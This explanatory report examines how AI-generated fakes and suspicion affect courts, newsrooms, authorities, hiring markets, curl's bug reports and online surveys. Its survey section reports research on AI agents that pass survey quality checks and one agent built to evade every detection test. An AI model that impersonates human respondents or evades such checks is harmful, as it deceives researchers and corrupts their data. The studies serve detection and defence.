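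In an earlier survey of 3,013 internet users by Germany's state media authorities, 76% were concerned about the credibility of the media when AI is involved, and 56% saw AI as a threat to democracy, according to heise online's *AI in journalism*. This shows that people expect trust to decline, but it doesn't measure whether trust has declined, and respondents may be predicting how others will react.

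The Russian poll's headline translates as "46% of Russians have stopped believing video content on the internet". As АПН describes it, the poll found more broadly that 46% no longer believe what they see online. Many of them probably meant that they no longer believe everything they see, which would be sensible, rather than that they believe nothing. A single poll also can't show when they stopped, or whether AI was the reason.

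### Older causes of distrust

Adena and colleagues point out that trust in news has been low and declining in many countries since 2015, years before convincing AI images were easy to make. The Reuters Institute's figures also vary considerably. Overall trust was 38% in its 2020 report, more than two years before the release of ChatGPT, and 44% in its 2021 report. The 2026 figure is therefore a record low by only one point. The series can change by several points in a year, and the set of countries it covers has also changed.

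AI tools were available across most of the 48 markets in 2026, but trust fell in only 29. This suggests that local causes matter, though it doesn't rule out AI as a cause, because fakes may be more common in some countries than in others. Many respondents disliked how publishers covered immigration, inflation and international conflict, and these complaints don't depend on fake content.

In the United States, the share of adults who told the General Social Survey that most people can be trusted fell from 46% in 1972 to 34% in 2018. In Denmark, trust in others rose over much of the same period. Easily made synthetic media can't explain either change. Low trust today is therefore not evidence that AI has damaged it, though AI could still make an existing decline worse.

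### What people say and what they do

Stated distrust predicts behaviour poorly. In the Russian poll, 46% said they no longer believed what they saw online, but only 28% were ready to cut their use of social media and messaging apps. In the Reuters Institute's survey, weekly use of AI chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year despite concerns about accuracy. Subscribers to Süddeutsche Zeitung trusted the newspaper slightly less after the quiz but were slightly less likely to cancel.

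People can also keep using a source they don't believe. They may open social media to see friends, to pass the time or because everyone they know is there, while discounting every political clip they see. To learn whether distrust has changed behavior, researchers need to look at what people do when belief matters, such as whether they forward a clip, look for a second source or act on a warning.

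### Evidence that would show an effect of AI

The most basic missing evidence is how much of what people see is fake. Researchers could ask a panel of volunteers to share a random sample of what appears on their phones, have fact-checkers examine each item, and ask the volunteers how much of it they think is fake. Repeating this each year would show whether the volunteers' estimates rise and fall with the actual share of fakes. If trust fell as the estimates rose, while the actual share stayed flat, worry about fakes would be a more likely cause than the fakes themselves.

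Comparing trust in different kinds of content would help separate the effect of AI from older causes of declining trust. If AI is reducing trust, trust in video from unknown accounts should fall faster than trust in video from familiar broadcasters, and the gap should widen soon after better video generators reach the public. Suppose trust in unknown accounts fell from 40% to 25%, and trust in broadcasters fell from 60% to 55%. About 5 points of the 15-point fall would look like a general decline, and the other 10 could be due to AI or anything else that specifically affects unknown accounts.

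Sudden local events could provide stronger evidence. If a deepfake caused an uproar in one region just before an election, researchers could compare how trust changed there and in a similar region where few people had heard of the deepfake. They would need trust ratings from before the event, so it would help to collect them regularly.

A useful follow-up would repeat the Süddeutsche Zeitung quiz with people who have no news subscription and little trust in any outlet, then track their reading for several months. If they moved towards outlets with good records, the newspaper's result would apply well beyond loyal subscribers. If they read less news of every kind, the warning that helps a respected newspaper keep its subscribers would also be driving other people away from reliable information.

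## Cases from courts, newsrooms and public authorities

A reader can ignore a doubtful video, but a judge has to rule on it, an editor has to decide whether to publish it, and a railway controller may have to decide whether to stop the trains. When people in these jobs make mistakes, there is often a record, so their work provides some of the most direct evidence of the harm that fakes and distrust cause.

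### How courts decide whether a recording is real

US federal courts require little evidence that a recording is authentic before they let a jury see it. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party offering the recording needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what the party claims. Usually a witness who was there confirms that the recording shows what happened. The other side can then cross-examine the witness, call an expert and argue that the recording is false, and the jury decides. The rule resembles the truth default because recordings are easily admitted unless someone gives a reason to doubt them.

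When recordings are easy to fake, a witness may honestly vouch for one that someone has altered, and a lawyer can claim that any genuine recording is synthetic.

So far, judges have been skeptical of unsupported claims of fakery. In *R. v. Medow* (2025), an Ontario judge accepted that deepfakes exist and are improving, but rejected the suggestion that someone had tampered with police body-camera footage, because nothing supported it. Lee (2026), in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, describes guidance that cites the decision and advises judges not to accept such a claim merely because the technology exists, but also not to dismiss it out of hand. Some claims of fakery come from people who say they are victims. Delfino (2025) cites a 2021 case, *In re Woori Bank*, in which a man asked a court to order a social media platform to hand over information because,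 he said, an intimate image of him was a deepfake.

In the most alarming case, a confidential informant in Texas gave the government fabricated audiovisual material, and nobody objected in time to stop prosecutors from obtaining an indictment for something that had never happened. Prosecutors later had the case dismissed without explanation, and the fabrication came out in court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, stresses that nobody has established that AI made the material. Nothing on the public record suggests that a forensic examination exposed the fabrication.

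The committee that drafts the federal evidence rules learned of the Texas case only because a judge mentioned it in a survey. In January 2026, the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, surveyed federal trial and bankruptcy judges, and 931 replied, a response rate of 45%. Fifteen judges, or 1.6%, said that a litigant had challenged a photograph, video or audio recording as a deepfake, and most of them had seen this once. The survey counted only objections, so it missed any fake that nobody questioned. It also did not cover state courts, which hear most family disputes. A Virginia judge has called family cases a hotbed of fabricated images.

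### Why raising doubt is cheaper than dispelling it

The International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries people for war crimes and other atrocities, relies heavily on videos that witnesses post online. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (Dashti, 2026) uses "synthetic doubt" to mean the objection that such a video may be AI-generated or manipulated. The objection takes one sentence to make, but answering it may require the original file, the phone that recorded it, the platform's records, special software and an expert witness.

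Suppose a prosecutor has 50 videos and forensic examination costs $5,000 per video. A defence lawyer could object to all of them in an afternoon, and examining them all would cost $250,000. If the court examined only the four videos that showed a specific sign of tampering, it would cost $20,000. An objection can be worth making even if it eventually fails, because it delays the trial and costs the other side money.

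High costs can hurt the objector too. If a court refused to look into a video until the defence had proved it was fake, a defendant with no money for experts would have no way to challenge a real forgery. Dashti therefore proposes a test with three stages:

1. The party offering the item explains where it came from, how someone collected and stored it, and why it is reliable enough for its purpose. A recording of a commander ordering a crime needs a fuller explanation than a background picture.
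2. The party objecting gives a concrete reason to doubt that particular item, such as a missing original, inconsistent metadata (the file's record of when and how it was made) or a credible detector alert about one segment. "Videos can be faked" is not enough.
3. The judges respond in proportion. They might order the other side to hand over the original, hear an expert, look for corroboration or give the item less weight. They should rarely exclude it.

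The second stage is legally delicate because the ICC's founding treaty forbids the court to impose "any onus of rebuttal" on the accused. Dashti replies that the accused would have to give a reason but not prove anything, much as defendants at the ICC must already give notice of an alibi. If the prosecution holds the original file, the judges should consider ordering access to it before they reject an objection as too vague.

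Dashti applies the test to the case of Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander for whom the ICC issued an arrest warrant in 2017, based partly on execution videos on social media. To challenge the videos, he would have had to identify a specific problem, such as two versions that didn't match, and not just point out that such videos can be fabricated. No ICC chamber has yet decided a fully developed objection of this kind, so the test is untried.

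The test would stop unsupported objections better than those backed by a paid expert. Conflict footage has often gone through several phones and platforms, each of which may compress it or strip its metadata, so a wealthy defendant's expert could probably find something odd in most of it. A defendant who can't afford an expert might miss a real forgery. The judges would still have to decide which oddities matter.

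### The American proposals and the case for existing rules

American rule-makers have drafted something similar. Under the working draft of Rule 901(c), which Furman (2026) sets out in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, a party who says that generative AI fabricated an item must first present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that it did. The party offering the item must then persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic.

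The second step is a large change. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 40% chance that a recording is genuine, but accepts that a reasonable jury could be more confident. Today the judge would let the jury see it, but under the draft the judge would exclude it once the challenger had made the first showing. According to the draft's explanatory note, a witness's word will not ordinarily be enough at that point, because an honest witness can mistake a good fake for the real thing.

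That would be hard on people who have little evidence beyond their word. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts for the committee, has suggested eight kinds of fact that could support a challenge to a recording, including odd timestamps, a missing original file and gaps in the record of who held it. Brinsa points out that at most two of the eight concern what people can see or hear in the recording. A company whose system logs every file could answer such a challenge more easily than a tenant with a copy of a threatening voicemail.

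In May 2026 the committee decided not to propose the rule yet, because courts had so few examples, but to keep a draft ready. At its meeting in October, Shira Anderson of OpenAI said she did not believe a scientific method for detecting AI images would exist in the future. Devin Norder of Meta said people cannot distinguish the output of recent models from authentic media. Both work on provenance credentials, so they know the subject well but may favour credentials over detection. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as close to shelving the judiciary's AI rules, amid worries about burdens on lawyers and disagreement over how to define AI. Ontario has moved further. The text of its draft civil rules was due in November, according to *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026).

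The legal scholar Riana Pfefferkorn warned against panic in 2020. Courts have long dealt with forged documents and altered photographs, and they already have authentication requirements, expert witnesses, cross-examination and penalties for lawyers who mislead them. Two decisions support this view. In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld a judge's refusal to let a defendant show the jury how easy it is to fake a text message, because nothing connected the demonstration to the case. In 2021 a federal court in New York overturned a judgment for the defence because its lawyer had told the jury, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". According to Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges*, the 2026 survey also suggests that an objection that merely calls evidence a "deepfake" would fail in most federal courtrooms.

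The law professor Henry Zhuhao Wang and two colleagues disagree. They argue that the rules assume judges, jurors and lawyers can tell genuine from synthetic media well enough for the process to work, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026). The detection experiments suggest that this assumption is often false when people judge by eye and ear. But courts can also ask where a file came from and who has held it, which can expose a forgery that looks perfect, just as calling a grandson's own number can expose a perfect clone of his voice.

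Pfefferkorn's reply is therefore strong against false claims of fakery, which judges have so far handled sensibly, but weaker against fakes that nobody suspects, because cross-examination and expert analysis help only if somebody has a reason to use them. The record of the dismissed Texas case contains no ruling on whether the material was authentic.

### How newsrooms check footage

News organisations also receive a lot of footage from strangers, and some employ visual investigators to check it. Malachy Browne, who helped found the team at the *New York Times*, describes its work in the Reuters Institute's *New York Times' Malachy Browne on the future of visual investigations*. The team collects every video, picture and post it can find about an event, works out where each was filmed, and arranges them on a map and a timeline. After a strike in Iran, several videos appeared within about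 half an hour of each other. Once Browne knew where they were filmed, he could confirm that a school and the military site next to it had been hit in the same wave of attacks. Satellite images then showed that the strikes had been highly precise.

This method doesn't depend on spotting flaws in a file. To defeat it, a forger would have to make several videos from different places that matched one another, the landscape and the satellite images. AI has made this easier, but it is still much harder than making one convincing clip.

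Smaller newsrooms can make simpler checks. Poynter (2026) advises them to find out who first posted a clip, look for dubious material in that person's earlier posts, and slow the video down to study single frames and sounds. Henk van Ess, who trains investigators, estimates in the same piece that 60% to 70% of visual forensics is human work.

Checking visual evidence by hand is slow. When an AI model searched satellite images of Gaza for craters left by 2,000-pound bombs, it found more than 500 in areas Israel had designated as safe, and a reporter then checked every one. In CJR's *The Future of Visual Investigations, If We Can't Trust Our Eyes*, Manisha Ganguly of the *Guardian* recalls starting with a laptop, a phone and perhaps a camera, and says the work now requires very expensive software. Emily Tripp, who runs the monitoring group Airwars, says non-profits have to compete with newspapers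 that can buy the best satellite imagery. Budgets are also shrinking. *When seeing is no longer believing* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the BBC has closed its social media investigations unit.

AI only partly explains these difficulties. Alison Killing of the *Financial Times* says that much less footage has come out of Gaza and Iran than out of Syria and Ukraine, partly because people who commit abuses have learned how dangerous video can be to them. The satellite company Planet Labs stopped releasing daily images of the Middle East in April 2026. The field's best-known embarrassment came after an explosion at Gaza's Al-Ahli hospital in October 2023, when newsrooms analysed the same genuine videos and reached contradictory conclusions.

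Some investigators now distrust online content by default. Hadi Al Khatib, founder of the Syrian Archive, says that his team disbelieves what it sees online until it has collected information from several sources, which was not the case in 2011. This is sensible for professionals, because checking is their job and a false report could ruin their reputation. But this caution delays true stories and may exclude events that only one person filmed.

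Delay gives others time to spread a false account. When federal agents shot Renee Good and Alex Pretti in Minneapolis in January 2026, the investigative group Bellingcat expected the government to make untrue statements, so it published each verified finding immediately instead of waiting a day for a complete article.

### False alarms and false officials

Public authorities often have to act before they can check. On the night of 3 December 2025, after a small earthquake in north-west England, a picture appeared online that seemed to show severe damage to a railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail, which runs the line, stopped trains at about 12:30 a.m. and sent someone to inspect the bridge, who found no damage. The line reopened about an hour and a half later. Network Rail told the BBC that the hoax, probably made with AI, had delayed 32 trains.

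Network Rail was probably right to stop the trains even if its staff suspected a fake. If letting a train onto a broken bridge would do 10,000 times as much harm as the delay, stopping makes sense even when there is only a 1 in 5,000 chance that the picture is real. A safety authority therefore can't protect itself from hoaxes by becoming more sceptical. It has to act on every plausible one, and can reduce the disruption only by checking faster, perhaps with a camera at the bridge. Hoaxers exploited the same weakness with telephoned bomb threats long before AI.

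False alarms can also move markets. In May 2023 an AI-generated picture of an explosion near the Pentagon made the stock market dip, as Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026) note in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*. Officials soon said there had been no explosion, and prices recovered quickly.

Impersonating an official can be profitable. In February 2025 callers using what seemed to be the voice of Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, asked wealthy business people for money to free kidnapped journalists. Massimo Moratti, a former owner of the football club Inter Milan, sent nearly €1 million, which police later traced and froze. That summer, the US State Department warned its diplomats that someone had used an AI imitation of Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, to contact three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress. No loss was reported, but the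 warning gave its recipients a reason to doubt genuine messages from Rubio.

Officials can also call genuine footage fake. In a low-stakes case in September 2025, a video showed someone throwing things out of an upstairs window at the White House. The president's staff treated it as genuine and explained that a contractor was doing maintenance. Donald Trump then said it was probably AI, and joked that he might blame AI if something really bad happened.

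In Gabon, President Ali Bongo had been out of sight for more than two months after a stroke when his government released a New Year's video at the end of 2018. He looked stiff and strange, and opponents called the video a deepfake. A week later, soldiers attempted a coup and cited the speech as a reason to doubt that he could govern. Later analysis found no sign of manipulation in the video. But the soldiers' complaint was about Bongo's health, which was poor, and they might have attempted the coup even if no one had called the video a deepfake.

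Some authorities have begun to cite deepfakes as a reason to release less genuine footage. Law360's *Judiciary Cites AI Deepfakes In Opposing Courtroom Cameras* reports that the federal judiciary's policymaking body raised the danger when it opposed two bills to allow cameras in federal courtrooms. It had opposed cameras before, so deepfakes only added to its arguments. Keeping cameras out would not prevent fakes of judges, and it would leave the public with fewer genuine recordings to compare them with. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the evidence committee, has already been depicted as a maniacal Nazi in an AI video, according to Law360's *Deepfake Mocks Judge Spearheading Judiciary Deepfake Rule*.

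Nobody can tell from these cases how often such incidents happen, because each made the news only after something went wrong and someone noticed. The list would look much the same whether authorities had correctly ignored a hundred fakes or a million. Cases of lost trust are even harder to find, because a person who ignores a genuine flood warning after seeing too many fakes seldom tells anyone why. The survey of federal judges is more useful because it includes judges who had seen no deepfake disputes, and it suggests that such disputes are still rare in their courts.

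### What a provenance credential proves

The main technical remedy is to prove that real files are real. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies, maintains the leading standard for provenance credentials. A credential works like this:

1. A camera, editing program or AI generator records facts about a file, such as when and how it was made.
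2. It calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file's content.
3. It signs the facts and the hash with a secret digital key and attaches the signed record, called a manifest, to the file.
4. An editing program that supports the standard can add another signed record saying what it changed.
5. The viewer's software recalculates the hash, checks the signature and checks whether the signer is on a list of trusted ones.

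If the checks succeed, the viewer knows that the signed record is intact and belongs to this file. Dashti emphasises that this doesn't show that the signer or the device was trustworthy, or that the event happened as the picture suggests. A camera could add a valid signature to a photograph of a staged massacre, or of a screen showing a fake one. A valid credential can also record that AI made the picture.

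Signing can also fail. In September 2025, Nikon revoked the certificates for its credential service after a photographer found a way to make a Nikon camera sign an image from a camera without the signing feature.

More often, the credential doesn't reach the viewer. A screenshot removes it, and so do platforms that don't support the standard. Platforms that support it may still not show the credential. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with a credential to eight platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that it wasn't real, in a description they had to click to see. The publication Indicator posted more than 500 AI-generated images and videos on major platforms that year and found that the platforms correctly labeled only about 30% of them.

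Credentials are therefore most useful where someone receives the original file, such as when a photographer sends pictures to a newspaper or an investigator collects a witness's phone. They help much less in a social media feed. As long as most genuine files lack credentials, a missing credential is weak evidence that something is fake, and Dashti thinks judges should treat it as neutral in most cases.

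### Labelling laws and their side effects

The EU's AI Act requires companies to add machine-readable marks to the output of their AI generators, and requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose them. Publishers don't have to label AI-written news if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for these rules, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving companies until February 2027 to add the marks for generators already on the market.

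California's AI Transparency Act requires large AI companies to embed hidden marks in images, video and audio and to offer a free tool for detecting them. Legislators delayed its start from January to August 2026 and added further duties. From January 2027, large platforms must show users any provenance data they find and must not knowingly remove it. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must give users the option to embed such data. The duty on platforms could do the most good, because most provenance data is now lost there.

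Labels can also mislead, because they show how a picture was made but viewers may think they show whether the accompanying claim is true. Höltervennhoff and colleagues asked 1,354 people to rate the truth of news posts, some true and some false, each with either an AI-generated or a human-made image. Labelling the AI images made people less likely to believe the false claims posted with them, as lawmakers hope. But it also made people more hesitant to believe true claims with labelled AI images, and more likely to believe false claims with human-made images.

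People relied on the label when they should have been thinking about the claim. This leads to both general distrust of labelled content and unearned trust in unlabelled content. The unearned trust is worrying if platforms miss most AI images. If only 30% of fakes carry a label, the other 70% may look more believable than they would if nobody labelled anything.

Newspapers that label their own use of AI face a similar difficulty. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) had 40 people read articles with no notice about AI, a one-line notice or a detailed one. Only the detailed notice lowered readers' trust and their willingness to subscribe, although about two-thirds of readers said they preferred it. Both kinds of notice led readers to check an article's source more often. The one-line notice therefore encouraged checking without a measurable loss of trust, which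 is about the best result a label could achieve. However, the study was too small to rule out a modest loss.

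## Evidence from hiring, open submissions and dealings between strangers

An employer with 60 applications for a small job, or a programmer with a bug report from a stranger, usually has only the text to go on, whereas a judge can order a lawyer to hand over an original file. This used to be less of a problem because writing something specific took effort, and few people would make that effort for a job they didn't want or a bug they hadn't found.

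### Cover letters in an online labour market

Freelancer.com, where employers hire people for short remote jobs, has detailed records of what happened when that effort disappeared. *Making Talk Cheap*, by the economists Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert, uses about 2.7 million applications for 61,000 coding jobs between January 2021 and July 2024. The jobs had budgets of $30 to $250, and each applicant submitted a price and a short written proposal.

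To measure tailoring, Galdin and Silbert had a language model give each proposal 0, 1 or 2 points on nine questions. Five asked whether the worker had engaged with this particular job, for example by showing an understanding of its goal, and these counted double. The other four covered general qualities such as clear English. A worker who pasted in an old proposal and changed less than 4% of it scored zero on the five job-specific questions. The rescaled total ran from 0 to 18.

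Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the average score was 5.2, and applicants spent an average of less than a minute and a half reading the job post and writing a proposal. Employers could learn something even from that small effort. A proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as asking for $26 less. Workers who spent longer usually wrote more tailored proposals and, if hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

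In April 2023 the site gave some paying members a button that wrote proposals for them, and proposals from this tool averaged 11.9. By the spring of 2024, an extra standard deviation of tailoring was worth only $15, and tailoring no longer predicted whether a worker would do the job well. The time a worker spent on a proposal still predicted this, but employers couldn't see it. Among proposals written with the tool, those that took longer tended to score lower.

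The estimate of who gets hired comes from a simulation, because nobody can observe ability directly. Galdin and Silbert fitted a model to data from before ChatGPT, then worked out what would happen if proposals carried no information. Employers would hire workers in the top fifth for ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Wages would fall by 5%. Employers would lose almost nothing, because they would pay less for less able workers. The total gains from trade would fall by only about 1%. High-ability workers would lose the most, because in this market they tend to need higher pay and so do badly when employers choose on price.

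Employers came to rely more on workers' reputations. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied 5.8 million applications on the same site over eight months of 2023. After the tool's launch, the link between tailoring and hearing back from an employer weakened by 52%, with the largest drop among experienced employers. The link between hearing back and a worker's reputation score grew by 22%. They found no overall change in hiring, wages or job completion.

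This is close to the selective distrust that Levine recommends, and it happened within a month. But it favours people who already have a record. In Galdin and Silbert's data from before ChatGPT, 71% of the workers who applied had never won a job on the site. Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and other visible traits explain only about 3% of the differences in ability. Employers may therefore have moved to a signal that is hard to fake but not very informative.

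Results from other settings are mixed. *Labor market signals* (2026) found that AI improved cover letters, especially weak ones, but didn't win applicants more interviews, because the improvements were mostly in standard passages that matter little to recruiters. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, the economist Bo Cowgill argues that AI can make differences between applicants harder or easier to see, depending on conditions. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) reports that this preference is independent of candidate quality, so when employers use AI to read applications, an applicant's choice of chatbot could affect who gets an interview.

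### Bug reports to curl

curl, a free program for transferring data with billions of installations, relies partly on strangers to find its security flaws, and until early 2026 it paid them. The maintainers could assume that anyone who sent a detailed report had at least found something, because inventing a convincing crash took skill. AI removed that assurance. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, dissects one AI-written report. The faulty function it described did not exist, the debugging session was made up, and the crash did not happen.

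Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, tried milder measures before the project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. According to LWN, a form that asked people to declare their use of AI worked for three or four reports, after which they stopped admitting it. People he banned could open new accounts the next day, and public shaming helped, but not enough.

The reports then got much better. By April, according to Stenberg's post *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), they were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, and 15% to 16% were confirmed as vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before AI. Ending the payments removed one reason to send rubbish. But people from many other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they were seeing the same trend, which suggests that better AI tools caused much of the improvement. Stenberg adds in *ignore the slop* (2026)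 that curl had received hundreds of reports in recent months, all involving AI and typically accurate.

Accurate reports were exhausting too. Curl was receiving about ten new ones a day, each taking hours or days to assess, according to Stenberg's weekly report of 24 October 2026. At three hours each, ten reports a day would occupy nearly four people full time. In early November, a scanning service run by Anthropic, which curl had asked to join, sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the service itself rated 44 of them as low severity.

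At curl, the share of fake submissions fell, but the total work of checking submissions still rose. Messages that are easy to produce can overwhelm the people who receive them even when nobody is lying.

curl now handles all but the most serious reports in public, so that more people can help. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, concedes that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit the flaws. The project also allows each contributor only two proposed code changes at a time, whether or not they use AI. These measures cost honest people something. A skilled researcher no longer gets paid for a real find, and a productive contributor has to wait.

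### Stories, papers and grant applications

Editors and research bodies had long accepted submissions from almost anyone, because few people could produce many. In February 2023 the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* closed to submissions after banning more than 500 people in under three weeks, mostly for machine-written stories. It reopened the next month with its own filter. The US National Institutes of Health limited each scientist to six grant applications a year from September 2025, after at least one had submitted more than 40 in a single round. The AI conference IJCAI introduced a $100 submission fee for its 2026 meeting but waived it for papers whose authors had submitted nothing else.

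Another response is to ask for something AI can't easily supply. *Generative AI & Two Forms of Decoupling* (2026) cites a report about a publication that now takes pitches only by phone, and another about colleges that are returning to oral exams. A phone call lets an editor check that a writer can discuss the idea, but it shuts out writers who are deaf or stammer, and it is awkward for those in distant time zones. The limit on grant applications does less harm, since very few scientists ever wanted to submit more than six. A $100 fee for extra papers also seems fairly mild, though that is a lot of money for a student in a poor country.

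Peer review is harder to protect, because conferences need more reviewers as they receive more papers. Authors trust that a reviewer has read their work. In November 2025, *Nature* reported that Pangram, a company that sells AI detection, had analyzed about 75,800 reviews for a leading machine-learning conference and judged 21% of them to be entirely AI-generated. Some of those reviewers may have read the paper carefully and had a chatbot write up their notes, but the author can't tell.

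### AI respondents in online surveys

Researchers who recruit people online have assumed that a coherent answer comes from a person. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of standard quality checks in 6,000 trials. The checks included logic puzzles and questions designed to trap software.

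This showed what was possible but didn't measure how often it happened. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, looked for AI respondents on seven platforms. They tried 12 tests on 211 people who took the survey in person, and kept the five that people rarely failed but ordinary AI agents often failed. One test measured typing rhythm, and others used instructions hidden in transparent text that only software would read.

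| Where respondents came from | Failed at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|
| In person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 19.6% |
| CloudResearch/MTurk | 41.0% |

These figures may overstate the number of AI agents, because a person who pastes in text or looks up an answer could also fail. Each platform supplied only 76 to 205 respondents, so differences between neighbouring rows mean little, but the gap between the best and worst platforms is too large to dismiss.

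An expert who knew all the tests built an agent that Zhang and colleagues never caught. It took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with about 8 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run for a $1 payment. The tests therefore protect surveys mainly by making fraud unprofitable, and this protection will weaken as agents get cheaper.

People can also do a survey themselves and ask a chatbot for some of the answers. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) compared the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with their 712,930 survey submissions. Two-thirds of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but it had helped with only 1% of submissions, and that rate did not rise in more than three years. 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. The study covered only ChatGPT, so the true rate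 of chatbot use may be higher. Researchers paid for 99.6% of the assisted submissions, including all 60 that had a payment decision and came from studies whose instructions clearly forbade AI.

Some studies suggest a bigger problem. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question. But people copy and paste for many reasons, and open questions are the ones they are most tempted to give to a chatbot.

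Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood and others overstate the danger, though one member of their own team works for Prolific and another used to advise it. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific's own checker caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and flagged none of the 124 completed by people. A company's test of its own product deserves some suspicion, but Zhang and colleagues independently found that Prolific's respondents failed about as rarely as people tested in person.

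Fraud in online surveys is also older than chatbots. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes people who bought and sold worker accounts and filled in surveys from other countries in poor English. Many researchers had mistaken these people for bots.

The most reliable remedy is to meet respondents or choose them in advance. *Public opinion trends in American society* notes that fake respondents are almost impossible in face-to-face surveys, which Westwood recommends using more. These surveys are far too expensive for most graduate students, who would have to go back to studying other students. Identity checks are cheaper, but they exclude people who have no documents or won't show them to a survey company, and surveys probably reach too few of those people already.

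### Suspicion between people

Effort matters in personal messages too. A friend who writes a careful apology shows that they have thought about what they did. Wojtowicz and DeDeo argued in *Undermining Mental Proof* (2024) that AI can make cooperation harder by removing this kind of evidence. An essay in Persuasion, *You Can’t Trust Anything Anyone Writes*, imagines a worker whose supervisor sends congratulations that a chatbot obviously wrote. The worker begins to suspect everyone else in the office, then decides to save ten minutes by using a chatbot too.

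The essay offers no data, but an experiment that Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues published in 2023 supports part of its argument. Pairs of people chatted online, and some could use replies that an AI system suggested. Using the suggestions made conversations faster and more positive, and partners rated each other as closer and more cooperative. But people gave lower ratings to partners they suspected of using the suggestions. Suspicion, rather than the AI itself, seems to have lowered the ratings, although people may also have been quicker to suspect partners they already disliked.

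Many people now work together to settle suspicions that something is AI-generated. In De Vos (2026), *The rise of AI suspicion*, the computer scientist Jaron Mink discusses an analysis of more than 13,000 posts and 222,000 comments from two Reddit groups for judging whether images, videos and text are AI-generated. People do poorly at this in detection experiments, so such groups must often be wrong.

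A false accusation can force an innocent person to do a lot of work to clear themselves. In 2025 the *New York Times* reported on a student in Houston who got a zero because her professor believed a chatbot had written a mock cover letter she had submitted for an assignment. She got the mark back by sending the department 15 pages of dated drafts and notes. For a later assignment, she recorded 93 minutes of herself writing.

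AI-detection software can make such accusations more common. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 human-written essays for an English-language test. On average, the detectors labelled about 61% of them AI-generated, but they made few such mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. Newer detectors are more accurate, but if 20 of 200 students use AI, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will still flag 9 innocent students along with 18 who used AI.

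### Cloned voices

In January 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong joined a video call with fakes that looked and sounded like the company's finance chief and other colleagues. The employee had doubted the email that led to the call, but seeing several familiar people together overcame that suspicion. The employee then made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million, about $25 million.

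One fraud of that size is about five times the FBI's 2025 total for distress scams that used cloned voices. That total is tiny compared with the $2.95 billion in losses to impostors of every kind that people reported to the FTC in 2024. The FBI's count depends on victims knowing that the voice was cloned, and many never find out. But scammers can succeed without cloning a voice. Decades ago, grandparents were already sending bail money to callers who impersonated their grandsons badly, often because the caller blamed a broken nose for sounding different.

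Hanging up and calling the grandson back works well against scammers, but it can fail when the call is real. The police take people's phones when they arrest them, so a grandson who really is in jail won't answer his. His grandmother would have to look up the jail's number or ask a question only he could answer. Families can avoid this problem with little effort by agreeing on a code word in advance, provided the grandson remembers it when he is frightened.

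### Trust and economic growth

*Does Social Capital Have an Economic Payoff?* (Knack and Keefer, 1997) compared 29 market economies using a survey that asked whether most people can be trusted. Economic growth was about 0.8 percentage points a year faster where the share who said yes was ten points higher, after allowing for income, education and prices. If trust caused this difference, a ten-point fall in trust would leave an economy about 15% smaller after 20 years than it would otherwise have been.

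Trust could plausibly raise growth, because people who trust each other spend less on contracts, guards and lawsuits, and lend more readily to strangers. But growth could also make people more trusting, and honest courts could produce both trust and growth. Beugelsdijk, de Groot and van Schaik showed in 2004 that Knack and Keefer's result depends a good deal on which countries and which other factors the analysis includes. Results from a larger sample that Zak and Knack assembled in 2001, with more low-trust countries, held up better.

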